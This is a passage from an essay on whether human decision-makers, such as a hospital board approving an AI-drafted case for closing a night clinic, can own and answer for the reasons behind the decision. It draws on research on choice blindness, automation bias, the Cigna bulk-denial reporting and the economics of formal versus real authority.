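Deferring to someone else on a moral question is still sometimes sensible. A board member whose sister works at the clinic might be right to trust a colleague's judgement of what is fair over her own. Patients may also be better off with a correct decision that the board only half understands than with a mistake that it fully understands. Hills's argument therefore supports a condition on owning the reasons for a decision, but it should not be used to judge whether the decision was right.

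Her view also leaves plenty of room for advice. Hinchman describes McMyler's distinction between telling someone a claim and arguing for it, where arguing leaves the hearer to draw her own conclusion. A draft statement that argues for closure gives the member reasons she can judge for herself. If she works through the argument and finds it good, it becomes hers, and she no longer depends on the system for that step. She still depends on the system for the figures and for leaving out nothing important.

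### Thermometers and track records

People can reasonably rely on an instrument that cannot answer for itself. If a thermometer shows 39.4 degrees, the night nurse believes it, although no one has vouched for the reading. If a doctor doubts it, the nurse can take the temperature again or say that the hospital's technicians calibrated the thermometer in March. This is consistent with the argument, because the doctor's challenge goes to the nurse and the technicians.

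An AI system with a long record of correct results may deserve the same kind of reliance. If it had forecast night attendance for five years and rarely been far wrong, a member could cite that record to anyone who doubted the latest forecast. She couldn't explain how the system produced it, but most people who rely on weather forecasts couldn't explain how those are produced either.

Summaries are harder to validate than forecasts. The actual attendance eventually shows whether a forecast was right, but someone has to go back to the 900 pages to find out whether a six-page summary represents them fairly. A track record is also a good guide only to new cases that resemble the old ones.

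Babushkina, a philosopher at the University of Twente, illustrates this last problem with a person deciding whether to adopt an animal she cannot see. Her only information comes from an AI system that has classified the animal, from a photograph, as probably a dog. The system has a high reported success rate, but all the wolves in its training images stood in snow, so it identifies wolves by the snow in the background. The person doesn't know this, and she might adopt a wolf that was photographed on grass and bring it home to her children.

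Babushkina uses this case to argue that anyone who uses an AI output in a moral decision is obliged to evaluate it as a reason before acting on it. She separates responsibility *for* a decision, which concerns who should take the blame after harm has happened, from responsibility *in* a decision, which is the effort to avoid harm while there is still a choice. A parent may sincerely promise to accept the blame if the dog turns out to be a wolf, but the promise doesn't keep the wolf out of the house. The same applies to a board that announces it will take full responsibility for the closure without checking the summary.

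If the output is not a good reason to believe that the animal is a dog, the parent lacks a sufficient reason to decide either way. Babushkina says the parent should then look for other confirmation or accept that she is taking a risk with other people's safety.

Babushkina also claims that a belief based on such an output is never knowledge, because even a true one is true largely by luck. This seems too strong, since her example depends on the user not knowing that the success rate applies only to photographs of a certain kind. If testers had tried the system on wolves in summer and corrected it, much of the luck would disappear, and a user could rely on the result much as the nurse relies on the thermometer.

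How much checking is reasonable probably depends on the stakes. Freedman argues in *Testimony and Epistemic Risk* that the more a hearer risks by believing something, the more evidence she needs for it. On this view, the same record might justify following the system's advice to order next month's bandages but not its advice to close the clinic.

### Replying and answering

Unlike a thermometer, which only gives a reading, a language model can respond to the nurse's objection at any length she likes, so it might seem that the board can refer challenges to the system after all.

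Suppose a member types in the nurse's question about the eleven minutes. The system points to a page of the ambulance logs and adds that the average leaves out the nights when the main road was closed. The member can then open the page, check the figure, and tell the nurse that the journey takes longer on some nights. She is still the one answering the nurse's challenge, with the system's help.

To answer for a claim, someone has to be committed to it over time. If the finance director gave the board a figure in March, he can't respond to a nurse's question about it in June as if he had never given it. He must defend the figure or withdraw it, and he may lose the board's trust if the error is bad enough. A language model may have no record in June of the summary it produced in March, and its vendor may have replaced it with another version. Its reply may support or contradict the figure depending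 on how someone words the question. The hospital could stop using the system after an error, as it would with a faulty thermometer, but that wouldn't make the system answerable for its advice.

McMyler's account implies that a hearer has no right to defer challenges to a liar, because the liar only pretends to take responsibility. Hinchman finds this implausible, since a liar still owes an answer even if he can't or won't give one. A language model, by contrast, can almost always produce a reply, but it is hard to see what would oblige it to.

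Some researchers go further and deny that language models hold any view they could defend. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that these models are not epistemic agents. A model repeatedly samples the next piece of text from a probability distribution, and they say nothing in this procedure distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. They think connecting the model to documents makes its answers more convincing without giving it knowledge.

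Whether a model has beliefs is contested. A description of how it picks its next word may not settle the question, any more than a description of neurons firing would settle it for a person. Access to documents also lets a reader check the output, which is useful whatever the model knows. The argument about vouching doesn't depend on whether the model has beliefs. A bright ten-year-old, for example, has beliefs and can answer questions about them, but the hospital could not refer the nurse's objections to the child.

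Future systems might keep a lasting record of their claims, correct them publicly and be backed by a company that pays for their errors. Such systems would come much closer to answering for their advice, though most of the burden would fall on the company.

### Who can vouch for a system

A vendor can vouch for how often the system misquoted a document in tests, and the hospital can complain if the report was false. But the vendor has never seen the clinic's records, so it cannot say whether these six pages are fair. On McMyler's view, whom the vendor addressed would also matter. A general claim in a brochure seems a weaker basis for passing the buck than an assurance to this hospital about this use.

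The hospital's own validation team might test the system on earlier consultations and find that it tends to drop suggestions that fall outside the listed options. The team could then answer a challenge about how the system usually behaves, but somebody would still have to check whether it dropped the weekend-only proposal this time.

An analyst can answer that question if she compares the summary with the consultation replies and signs it. If she tells the board that the summary is fair, she has vouched for it, even though a machine wrote it, and the members can refer the nurse to her as they once referred people to the finance director. Her assurance is only as reliable as her checking. If she merely skimmed the six pages, the board has someone to blame but no better evidence that the summary is fair.

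Responsibility for a claim can also spread across a group. Boyd argues that when users of an online space share and vet information, the original speaker still has the main duty to answer challenges, but members of the community take on some of it. They do so because people who receive the information can reasonably expect it to have met the community's standards. A hospital where several departments comment on each summary might work similarly. But an AI-written summary may have no original speaker, so each department could assume that another has checked it.

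### Justifiable without being explainable

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people can trust a model that is reliable and ethically justifiable even if nobody can explain how it works. They think people are wrong to demand an explanation of opaque systems, as they often do. Doctors have recommended paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. Patients trust it because of clinical trials, and because they believe the institutions that certify drugs care about safety.

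Understanding a system isn't enough to make someone trust it either. The three philosophers imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates donor organs fairly, except that it lowers the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this rule would trust the algorithm less.

As in the dispute over tracking, Babic and colleagues' main argument depends on the difference between the reasons that move someone (*motivating reasons*) and the reasons that count in favour of an act (*normative reasons*). Tools that explain a model's decisions after the event seem to reveal motivating reasons. One such tool, LIME, fits a simple model around a single decision. If a bank refused Steve a loan, LIME might show that a higher income would have changed the result. But the simple model fits only cases close to Steve's, and another applicant would get a different one. Babic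 and colleagues conclude that such tools can't reveal motivating reasons, and that justification doesn't require them. They compare justifying a decision to hearing an appeal, in which the judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't try to discover what really moved her.

They think a patient called Tom, who is low in a queue for kidneys, is entitled to a justification. It might refer to how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and rules such as never counting race. They imagine a queue of 100 in which fifty older white patients in poor health all rank above fifty younger black patients in good health, and find this order hard to justify by its results. They accept that someone might defend the process if a lottery had produced the order, but doubt that a lottery is an acceptable way to allocate organs in ordinary circumstances.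 They leave open whether a justification should rest on the process, the outcome or both.

This view is permissive for a board, since members would not need to know how a forecasting model computes its results. But Babic and colleagues also hold that people generally should not automate the justification. Facts alone cannot determine which ethical principle should take priority, and Babic and colleagues doubt that machines are good at choosing between competing values. The clinic's board has done nearly the opposite, since the AI system drafted the statement of reasons, the part of the work they would reserve for people.

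This restriction may be stricter than necessary. Finding a weak step in an argument is usually easier than constructing a sound argument, so a member might do better criticising an AI draft than starting from scratch. But she can also come to believe something false because the draft is well written. The essential requirement seems to be that a person weighs cost against travel and decides on an answer, regardless of who or what wrote the first version.

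Explanation is harder to separate from reliability. An explanation of how a system works doesn't justify a decision, but it can show whether the system is as reliable as the justification assumes. In Babushkina's example, the user could have discovered that the system was unreliable by learning that it relied on the snow in the photographs. More varied testing would also have revealed this, but only if a tester had thought to include a photograph of a wolf on grass.

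Babic and colleagues think some automated decisions don't need a justification. They see little sense in justifying each trade an algorithm makes on a stock exchange, but they think a patient who is refused scarce medical care may have a right to a justification. This is partly because a morally sensible account of the decision shows the patient respect, even when it doesn't change the outcome.

### The right to a decider who bears the weight

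In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka thinks that respect sometimes requires more than a good justification. Her examples are judges and doctors, who already have duties to particular people. When a judge sentences a defendant to life in prison, she argues, the defendant deserves someone who appreciates what the sentence means for him, endorses it as right for him, and tells him so. She calls this *bearing the moral weight* of the decision.

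The argument rests on *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as human moral agents. Susienka holds that an AI system cannot give this respect because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability, and that a judge who only reports the system's output does not give it either. This respect is still missing even if every human expert would have reached the same verdict, so greater accuracy cannot supply it. Her concern differs from the worry about responsibility gaps because it applies even when nothing has gone wrong.

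Susienka also thinks delegation harms the people who delegate. A judge who only passes on a result may stop asking whether the law is just, a question she might keep asking if she had to impose the sentence herself. Following John Dewey, Susienka fears that citizens who hand over enough decisions will lose their sense of responsibility for their society. She offers no measurements to support this prediction about behaviour.

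One of her supporting arguments is weak. She objects that an AI system judges a person by statistics about similar people, when he deserves to be judged on his own case. But a doctor's prognosis also draws on what happened to earlier patients with the same disease. A better objection is that a doctor can notice something about this patient that the statistics leave out, though this advantage may shrink as systems take in more of a patient's history.

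One objection is that many people would rather have the right answer than an adviser who can answer for it. A patient with an ambiguous scan may not care whether anyone is morally responsible for her diagnosis if the machine makes fewer mistakes. A defendant from a group that courts have long treated unfairly might prefer a less biased machine to a human judge. Susienka concedes much of this. She doesn't want to stop people from having an AI judge if they prefer one, and she allows that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall. She also cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, which she takes partly as a sign of how far people have lost trust in one another. The poll predates today's language models and asked about legislators, so it is weak evidence of what a patient would want.

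Dignity and accuracy often don't conflict. A doctor can use the more accurate system to read the scan, decide with the patient what to do about the result, and sit with her while she takes it in. They do conflict when the doctor's own judgement would make the outcome worse, and giving a patient the wrong treatment so that a human can choose it would be a poor way to respect her.

The right to a human decision protects the patient, so she can presumably waive it. But closing the night clinic affects thousands of people, and a family willing to let a machine decide cannot waive the right for another family. Susienka argues that the public should deliberate about which decisions to reserve for people. The board could begin by asking the clinic's patients.

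## Real reasons and reasons supplied afterwards

Suppose the board member gives the night nurse an excellent answer, and the audience concludes that the reasons are the board member's own. She may have had them in mind when she voted, or she may have put them together at the microphone, and her answer could be word for word the same in either case.

Psychologists call it *confabulation* when a person sincerely gives a reason that did not influence her. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an example from Nisbett and Wilson, who asked people to compare four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position and they talked about differences between the stockings.

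A reason given after the vote can still be a good one, but it doesn't show that anyone on the board had considered the longer journeys beforehand.

### Defending choices they had not made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) separated people's choices from their explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of 354 trials, and in no more than 26% when all later claims to have noticed were included. The researchers named this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

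Most people explained the choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had originally picked, praising a smile that the swapped face didn't have. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest.

Few people have much at stake in a choice between two photographs, so *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions instead. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate how far they agreed with twelve statements, on a scale from 1 to 9. A glued slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, so someone who had opposed government monitoring of e-mail now appeared to support it. When asked to read out and explain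 their answers, participants noticed 41% of the reversals immediately, but 69% of participants accepted at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

The more strongly people had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to notice the reversal. But people still missed 31% of the reversals when they had chosen an extreme end of the scale, and those who described their moral convictions as strong did no better than anyone else.

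Wu applied the method to text written by AI. He recruited 50 people online to read pairs of answers from an AI system and pick the better one, as companies ask people to do when training language models. For four of the twenty pairs, he then showed participants the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, but then praised the swapped answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

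Approving a machine's draft is fairly similar to what Wu's participants did, but they were judging short texts on subjects that mattered little to them, and no system was advising them. In a closer test, managers would approve an AI recommendation, then researchers would swap it for the one the managers had rejected and ask them to defend the replacement.

### Failing to notice or failing to object

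Perhaps people notice the switch but keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Each person saw eight swaps, and people objected to 56% of them at the time. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick, showed everyone all the pairs and asked them to pick out the swapped ones. People correctly identified 84% of the swaps and wrongly picked few other pairs. On average, their pupils had also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned.

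Ten of the 41 never objected. Nine of those ten said they had taken the wrong pictures for part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen anyway.

This is strong evidence against the claim that people usually don't know what they chose. It is weaker evidence about the original experiment, in which people held the photograph and could not blame a computer. Johansson had also anticipated the objection, telling the British Psychological Society's research digest in 2005 that interviews after the experiment had confirmed the effect and that fear of saying something odd did not explain it.

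The dispute matters less for judging an approver's explanation than for psychology. If Johansson is right, people can sincerely defend a choice they never made, while if Grassi and colleagues are right, some of them do it knowingly because the situation seems to call for it. A board member who privately opposed the closure but thinks defending it in public is part of her job is in much the same position as those eight participants.

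### What an explanation can show

A public explanation could show an examiner a lot about how well the member can defend the closure now, but the experiments imply that it would reveal very little about what motivated her in March.

A hospital board leaves more evidence of its reasons than somebody choosing a photograph does. Suppose that, before anyone opened the AI summary, each member had written three sentences about what mattered most to them. The nurse could compare those notes with the published statement. A difference wouldn't prove confabulation, because the member may have read something that changed her mind, but she could be expected to say what it was. Her other votes are evidence too. If she says that travel mattered a lot to her, the nurse can ask whether she raised it when the hospital moved its maternity unit.

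The timing of a reason matters in law as well, where a public body often cannot rescue a decision with reasons it invented later.

Defending a position can also change what a person thinks. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face preferred it in later choices, and others in which reversed answers on political questions shifted how people intended to vote. The member who improvises a case for closure in June may therefore sincerely believe it by July. By then she might understand it, endorse it and be ready to defend it, so she would own the reasons. But this wouldn't show that the board owned them when it voted.

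### Signing what a machine wrote

An approver who is given an AI-drafted statement doesn't even have to make up reasons afterwards, because the recommendation comes with them. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2024) reports two experiments, with 30 and 96 participants, on text that an AI system had written for people. Participants did not consider themselves the text's owners or authors, yet they tended not to declare the system as an author. They gave more credit to a ghostwriter they believed to be human.

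Those experiments used models that are now several generations old. They measured how people felt about the text and whom they named as its author, but not whether they could have defended it.

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint, Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. The gap narrowed in later sessions, when people could expect the question. Quoting is also a harsh test, because someone can forget the wording of a report and still know why she agrees with it. But a person who can't remember what her document says will find it hard to notice when an objection undermines it.

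Drafting help can also shift the writer's opinion. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant set up to favour one side wrote more in favour of that side, and their answers to a later survey moved the same way. Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts on other social issues, even when people were warned about the bias. This is a problem for any measure of endorsement, since a manager who has written a paper with such an assistant may agree with every line partly because the assistant suggested it.

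The effect is not universal. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Average donations did not differ, however, so rating an adviser as convincing does not show that someone will follow its advice. People may hold firmer views about giving away money than about social media, though an unchanged average could also hide people moving in opposite directions.

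### What approvers do with machine output

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. It can affect people before they make a choice, by making them less willing to leave a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people with AI advice were less willing to suspend judgment, even when the advice was wrong and the researchers paid for accuracy. Higher payments led people with advice to admit ignorance more often, but still less often than people without it. A finished recommendation may make a board less likely to send a paper back for more evidence.

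Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they gave 1,372 people puzzles with an obvious wrong answer and a right one that takes a little thought. People could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was about 25 percentage points above the no-assistant level when the assistant was right, and about 15 points below it when the assistant was wrong. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors.

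That last result is the most worrying for ownership, because confidence is one of the few signs of ownership that a chairman can see in a meeting. But the experiments used puzzles, whose answers anyone can check in a minute or two, and the participants had no reason to remember or defend their answers. The experiments measure whether people thought about an answer before giving it, which is only part of what an authoriser has to do.

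Professionals working in their own field also let errors through. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary-care doctors answer 18 simulated patient messages using AI-written drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. On average, doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

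These doctors presumably knew enough medicine to catch the errors if they had looked for them. They resemble Walton's physician when she holds the right standards but signs without applying them to what she is signing. The experiment is good evidence of a lapse in checking, but weaker evidence of how often this happens to real patients, since the sample was small and the researchers chose the errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes trials in working clinics, where clinicians rarely used the drafting function and almost always had to edit the drafts before sending them.

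Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. The workers also described their effort shifting from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing the task to overseeing it.

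This survey shows an association between confidence and reported effort. It can't show that trusting AI made people think less, because they may trust it most on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. A shift from doing the work to overseeing it could also strengthen or weaken ownership. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026), a theoretical paper, explains why by distinguishing between carrying out a mental task and governing it. Someone who reports overseeing the AI may have set the criteria and decided when to stop, or may have followed a framing that the AI supplied.

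### Following a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on human oversight, with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The professionals took part in 2023 and received advice from a conventional predictive model, so the experiment predates the wide use of language models for this kind of work.

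The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from each of twelve pairs of these people, and earned more if they picked well. Some decided alone, while others saw recommendations from either a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who saw recommendations which system they had, and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

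The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when a system graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either system every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and found no automation bias.

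The advice still influenced people who rejected much of it. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair system, while those who used the generic system discriminated against women and Italian applicants, in line with its advice.

One result complicates attributability. Before seeing any applicants, the professionals had stated which characteristics they cared about and which types of applicant they preferred. These stated preferences predicted their choices about equally well whether they used a fair system, a generic one or none. The advice therefore added another influence without making their own values count for less. A banker could truthfully say that her decision expressed her own view of what makes a reliable borrower, and still be unaware that the system had tipped a few close cases towards men.

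The experiment compared groups, so it could not show which cases those were, and it never asked anyone to defend a particular choice to the person who lost. The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and they asked for more guidance on when to override the system. In their case, asking only about the machine's influence would miss part of the problem, because some of the reasons they gave came from their employer.

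### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were rejecting claims in bulk without opening the patients' files. A computer system checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor, who could sign off many denials at once. Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

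Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, that the software does simple sorting and is not AI, and that nobody loses treatment because of it, since the review comes afterwards. Patients sued in a federal court in California. In March 2025, the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. At that stage a judge assumes the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what the doctors had done.

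Nobody can form a view of a patient's case in 1.2 seconds. Cigna's best defence is probably that its doctors didn't need to, because they could have relied on a rule, as with repeat prescriptions. That defence would require that somebody had examined the list of accepted procedures and judged it medically sound, and that patients had agreed to the rule. The patients in the lawsuit argue that their insurance plans promised them a decision by a medical director.

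If a patient had phoned to ask why Cigna had refused to pay for her blood test, a competent doctor could have looked up her file and given a good medical explanation, even though no one at the company had thought about her case until then.

### What makes people check

Telling people to be careful seems to do little, but changing the order of work does more. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested *cognitive forcing functions*, which are design features that interrupt a quick, automatic response. They asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI. One design made people decide before they saw the suggestion, another hid it until they asked for it, and a third made them wait for it. People with these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

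Participants still followed some wrong suggestions, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Hospital staff who could choose their own software would therefore probably not choose one of these designs. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Other experiments support committing to a judgment first. Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support reduced their accuracy most when they saw it before making their own judgment. But in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not the AI was right.

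So committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice makes people more independent, but this improves their decisions only if the machine is wrong often enough. The case for committing first is stronger when the aim is ownership. The person has to base her first judgment on reasons she found without the system, and if she writes them down, others can later see which ones survived. If she changes her mind after reading the advice, she has to compare two positions and choose one. She could still stubbornly defend her first answer merely because it was hers.

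Holding people to account can also reduce their errors, depending on what they have to account for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. People who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions from the aid. The aid was a simple alarm system, and the study is more than 25 years old.

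Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review covers studies that compared accountability for the outcome with accountability for the process, which Skitka and colleagues did not do directly. They concluded that people think more carefully when they expect to explain their decision process to an audience whose opinion they don't know. People who already know what the audience wants tend to adopt its view. If people find out only after making a decision that they must explain it, they tend to look for arguments in its favour.

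The night nurse therefore influences the quality of the decision most if the members know in March that they will have to face her in June. If the chair announces the public meeting after the vote, it will mostly lead the members to defend their decision better.

Recent experiments with generative AI have put pressure on outcomes by rewarding people for being right. Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. This improved their accuracy, but people with a faulty assistant still did worse than they would have with no assistant. Doctors and board members seldom get such immediate feedback. If a board is wrong to close a clinic, it may not find out for three years, if it ever does.

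### When the human makes the decision worse

All these remedies assume that people should be checking the machine. One could object that a person who interferes with a good system mostly adds mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while the combination tended to do better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better.

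Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. There are presumably now more tasks in which AI outperforms people, and so more in which a human reviewer makes the result worse. But people may also have become better at using AI. In a 2025 trial published by Goh and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, 92 doctors worked through difficult treatment decisions. Those who had GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary reference sources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

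The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected advice that would have earned them more money. But the researchers paid them only for performance, and the generic system was accurate partly because it marked down women and Italians. An employer who thinks discrimination is wrong would not count every rejection of that system's advice as an error.

To calculate accuracy, somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as the right answer, as the researchers did in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. The night clinic decision has no right answer set in advance, because the board still has to settle how much a longer journey matters. A machine might well beat the board at forecasting attendance or measuring travel times, and the board would be wise to leave those jobs to it. The members could then spend their two hours deciding how much the longer journey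 matters.

When a machine's answers can be checked against known correct ones and it does better alone, human review of every case is hard to defend. If a system reads a certain kind of scan more accurately without a doctor's review, a doctor who must approve each reading will either approve it without scrutiny or occasionally replace a right answer with a wrong one. Patients would be better off if the hospital's doctors took responsibility for a rule about when to rely on the system. A doctor could then truthfully tell a patient that no human had judged her scan and explain why the hospital thought that was safer.

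## How preparing a recommendation can settle the decision

There is no tested rule for deciding whether to close the night clinic, so the hospital might have the AI system prepare the case and the board make the decision. This works only if the preparation leaves the board something to decide. It may not, because control tends to pass to whoever has the information, doubts about a finding can disappear before the finding reaches the board, and the wording of a summary usually contains value judgments.

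### Control follows information

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) explains how someone can keep the right to decide (*formal authority*) while losing control over the outcome (*real authority*). In its model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike at first, and each can put effort into learning how the projects would turn out. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project that is best for her, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because it is probably worth something to her and picking blindly might be disastrous. He then has real authority, even though she keeps the formal authority to overrule him.

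A small example shows how the quality of advice affects control. Let E be the probability that the authoriser finds the best option by herself, and e the probability that her adviser finds an option to recommend. The best option is worth 1 to her, and the adviser's choice is worth a share *a* of that. Suppose checking costs her E²/2, so that each extra bit of checking costs more than the last. Her expected payoff is then

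E + (1 − E)ea − E²/2.

The terms cover what she gets when she finds the best option, what she gets when she has only the adviser's choice, and the burden of checking. Further checking gains her 1 − ae per unit, because an option worth 1 replaces advice worth ae on average, and adds E per unit to her burden. She should stop where these are equal, at E = 1 − ae.

Suppose *a* is 0.9, so the adviser's choices are nearly as good as the best. Compare an adviser who finds an option half the time with one who nearly always does.

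| | Adviser succeeds 50% of the time | Adviser succeeds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Authoriser finds the best option herself (E) | 55% | 14.5% |
| Adviser settles the matter, (1 − E)e | about 23% | about 81% |
| Neither finds an option | about 23% | about 4% |
| Authoriser's payoff after the cost of checking | 0.60 | 0.87 |

As the adviser improved, the authoriser sensibly checked less, and nobody in this example was lazy or dishonest. She is also better off by her own measure, which is awkward for anyone who wants to keep people in control. A hospital board that hands real authority to a good AI system in this way may get better decisions. But in four cases out of five, its members would be approving a choice they had not worked out themselves, and the night nurse would be asking them about reasons they had never tested.

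The European Union's highest court has treated a credit score as a decision in itself when a lender relies heavily on it.

### When the board starts checking

The formula assumes that the authoriser does her own research before she knows whether the adviser will have anything to propose. As Aghion and Tirole point out, if she waits for his proposal, e drops out of her calculation because she already has the proposal. In the worked example, she can then gain only 1 − a by finding something better, so she sets E at 0.1 however often the adviser succeeds.

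An adviser who succeeds more often still settles more decisions, from 45% of cases if he succeeds half the time to about 86% if he succeeds 95% of the time. This version probably fits a hospital board better, since most members open the papers when they arrive. The two economists mention that company directors and outside thesis examiners usually have to approve the document if they get involved only after receiving it.

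The key factor in this version is how far the authoriser trusts the adviser's choices. The model assumes that she knows the right value of *a*, but a board may easily misjudge it. If members believe that the system's recommendations are worth 0.9 of the best option when they are worth 0.6, the board will set its checking at 0.1 when it should be 0.4. Although an AI system has no career to advance, *a* can still be low if the system ranks the options by a criterion the board would have rejected, and members are unlikely to discover that without checking.

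People in the model learn either everything about the options or nothing. Real board members often know one useful thing, such as that the bus company plans to withdraw its evening service, and this may be enough for them to send a proposal back. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar case in a footnote, where one of the options would do real harm and an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves that his proposal isn't the harmful one. His proof must be *hard information*, which she can verify instantly and without effort. She can treat *soft information* only as a suggestion. An AI summary that links each figure to a page of the ambulance logs brings some of its content closer to hard information, although opening the logs still takes time.

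The model also depends on the assumption that a best option exists and only has to be found, but the clinic's board hasn't yet agreed on what "best" means.

### Too many papers and too little time

A superior can lose real authority even if her advisers don't change. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who supervises several people and whose cost of checking depends on the total amount she does. With the costs in the worked example, she does the same total amount of checking however many proposals she receives, and divides it among them. Suppose AI drafting lets the hospital's managers send the board three papers in the time they once took to write one. The board's chance of finding the best option by itself then falls from 14.5% to just under 5% on each paper.

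Sharing the work among the members may not solve this. When several superiors split the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to check. With checking costs like those in the example, the group as a whole checks less than one superior would.

Urgency has a similar effect. The sooner a proposal will lose its value, the less time it makes sense to spend examining it, and a superior who trusts her subordinate enough will approve it without checking. AI could help by leaving more time for review. If a system writes in an afternoon what used to take an analyst three weeks, board members gain nearly three weeks to examine it, unless the chair brings the meeting forward.

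Work that begins before approval can also limit an authoriser's choice. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate starts a project without permission and his superior can stop it later. She will let a poor project continue if she would lose more by stopping it than she would gain from switching to a better one. Board members who would prefer to keep the clinic open may still vote to close it if managers have already told the night staff to look for other posts.

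Outsiders can't easily tell how much real authority a board has left. Its rejection rate can mislead because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, subordinates don't propose what they expect their superiors to refuse. The hospital's board might also approve 98 of 100 AI recommendations either because the system serves its aims very well or because the members have stopped reading.

### Keeping the human adviser interested

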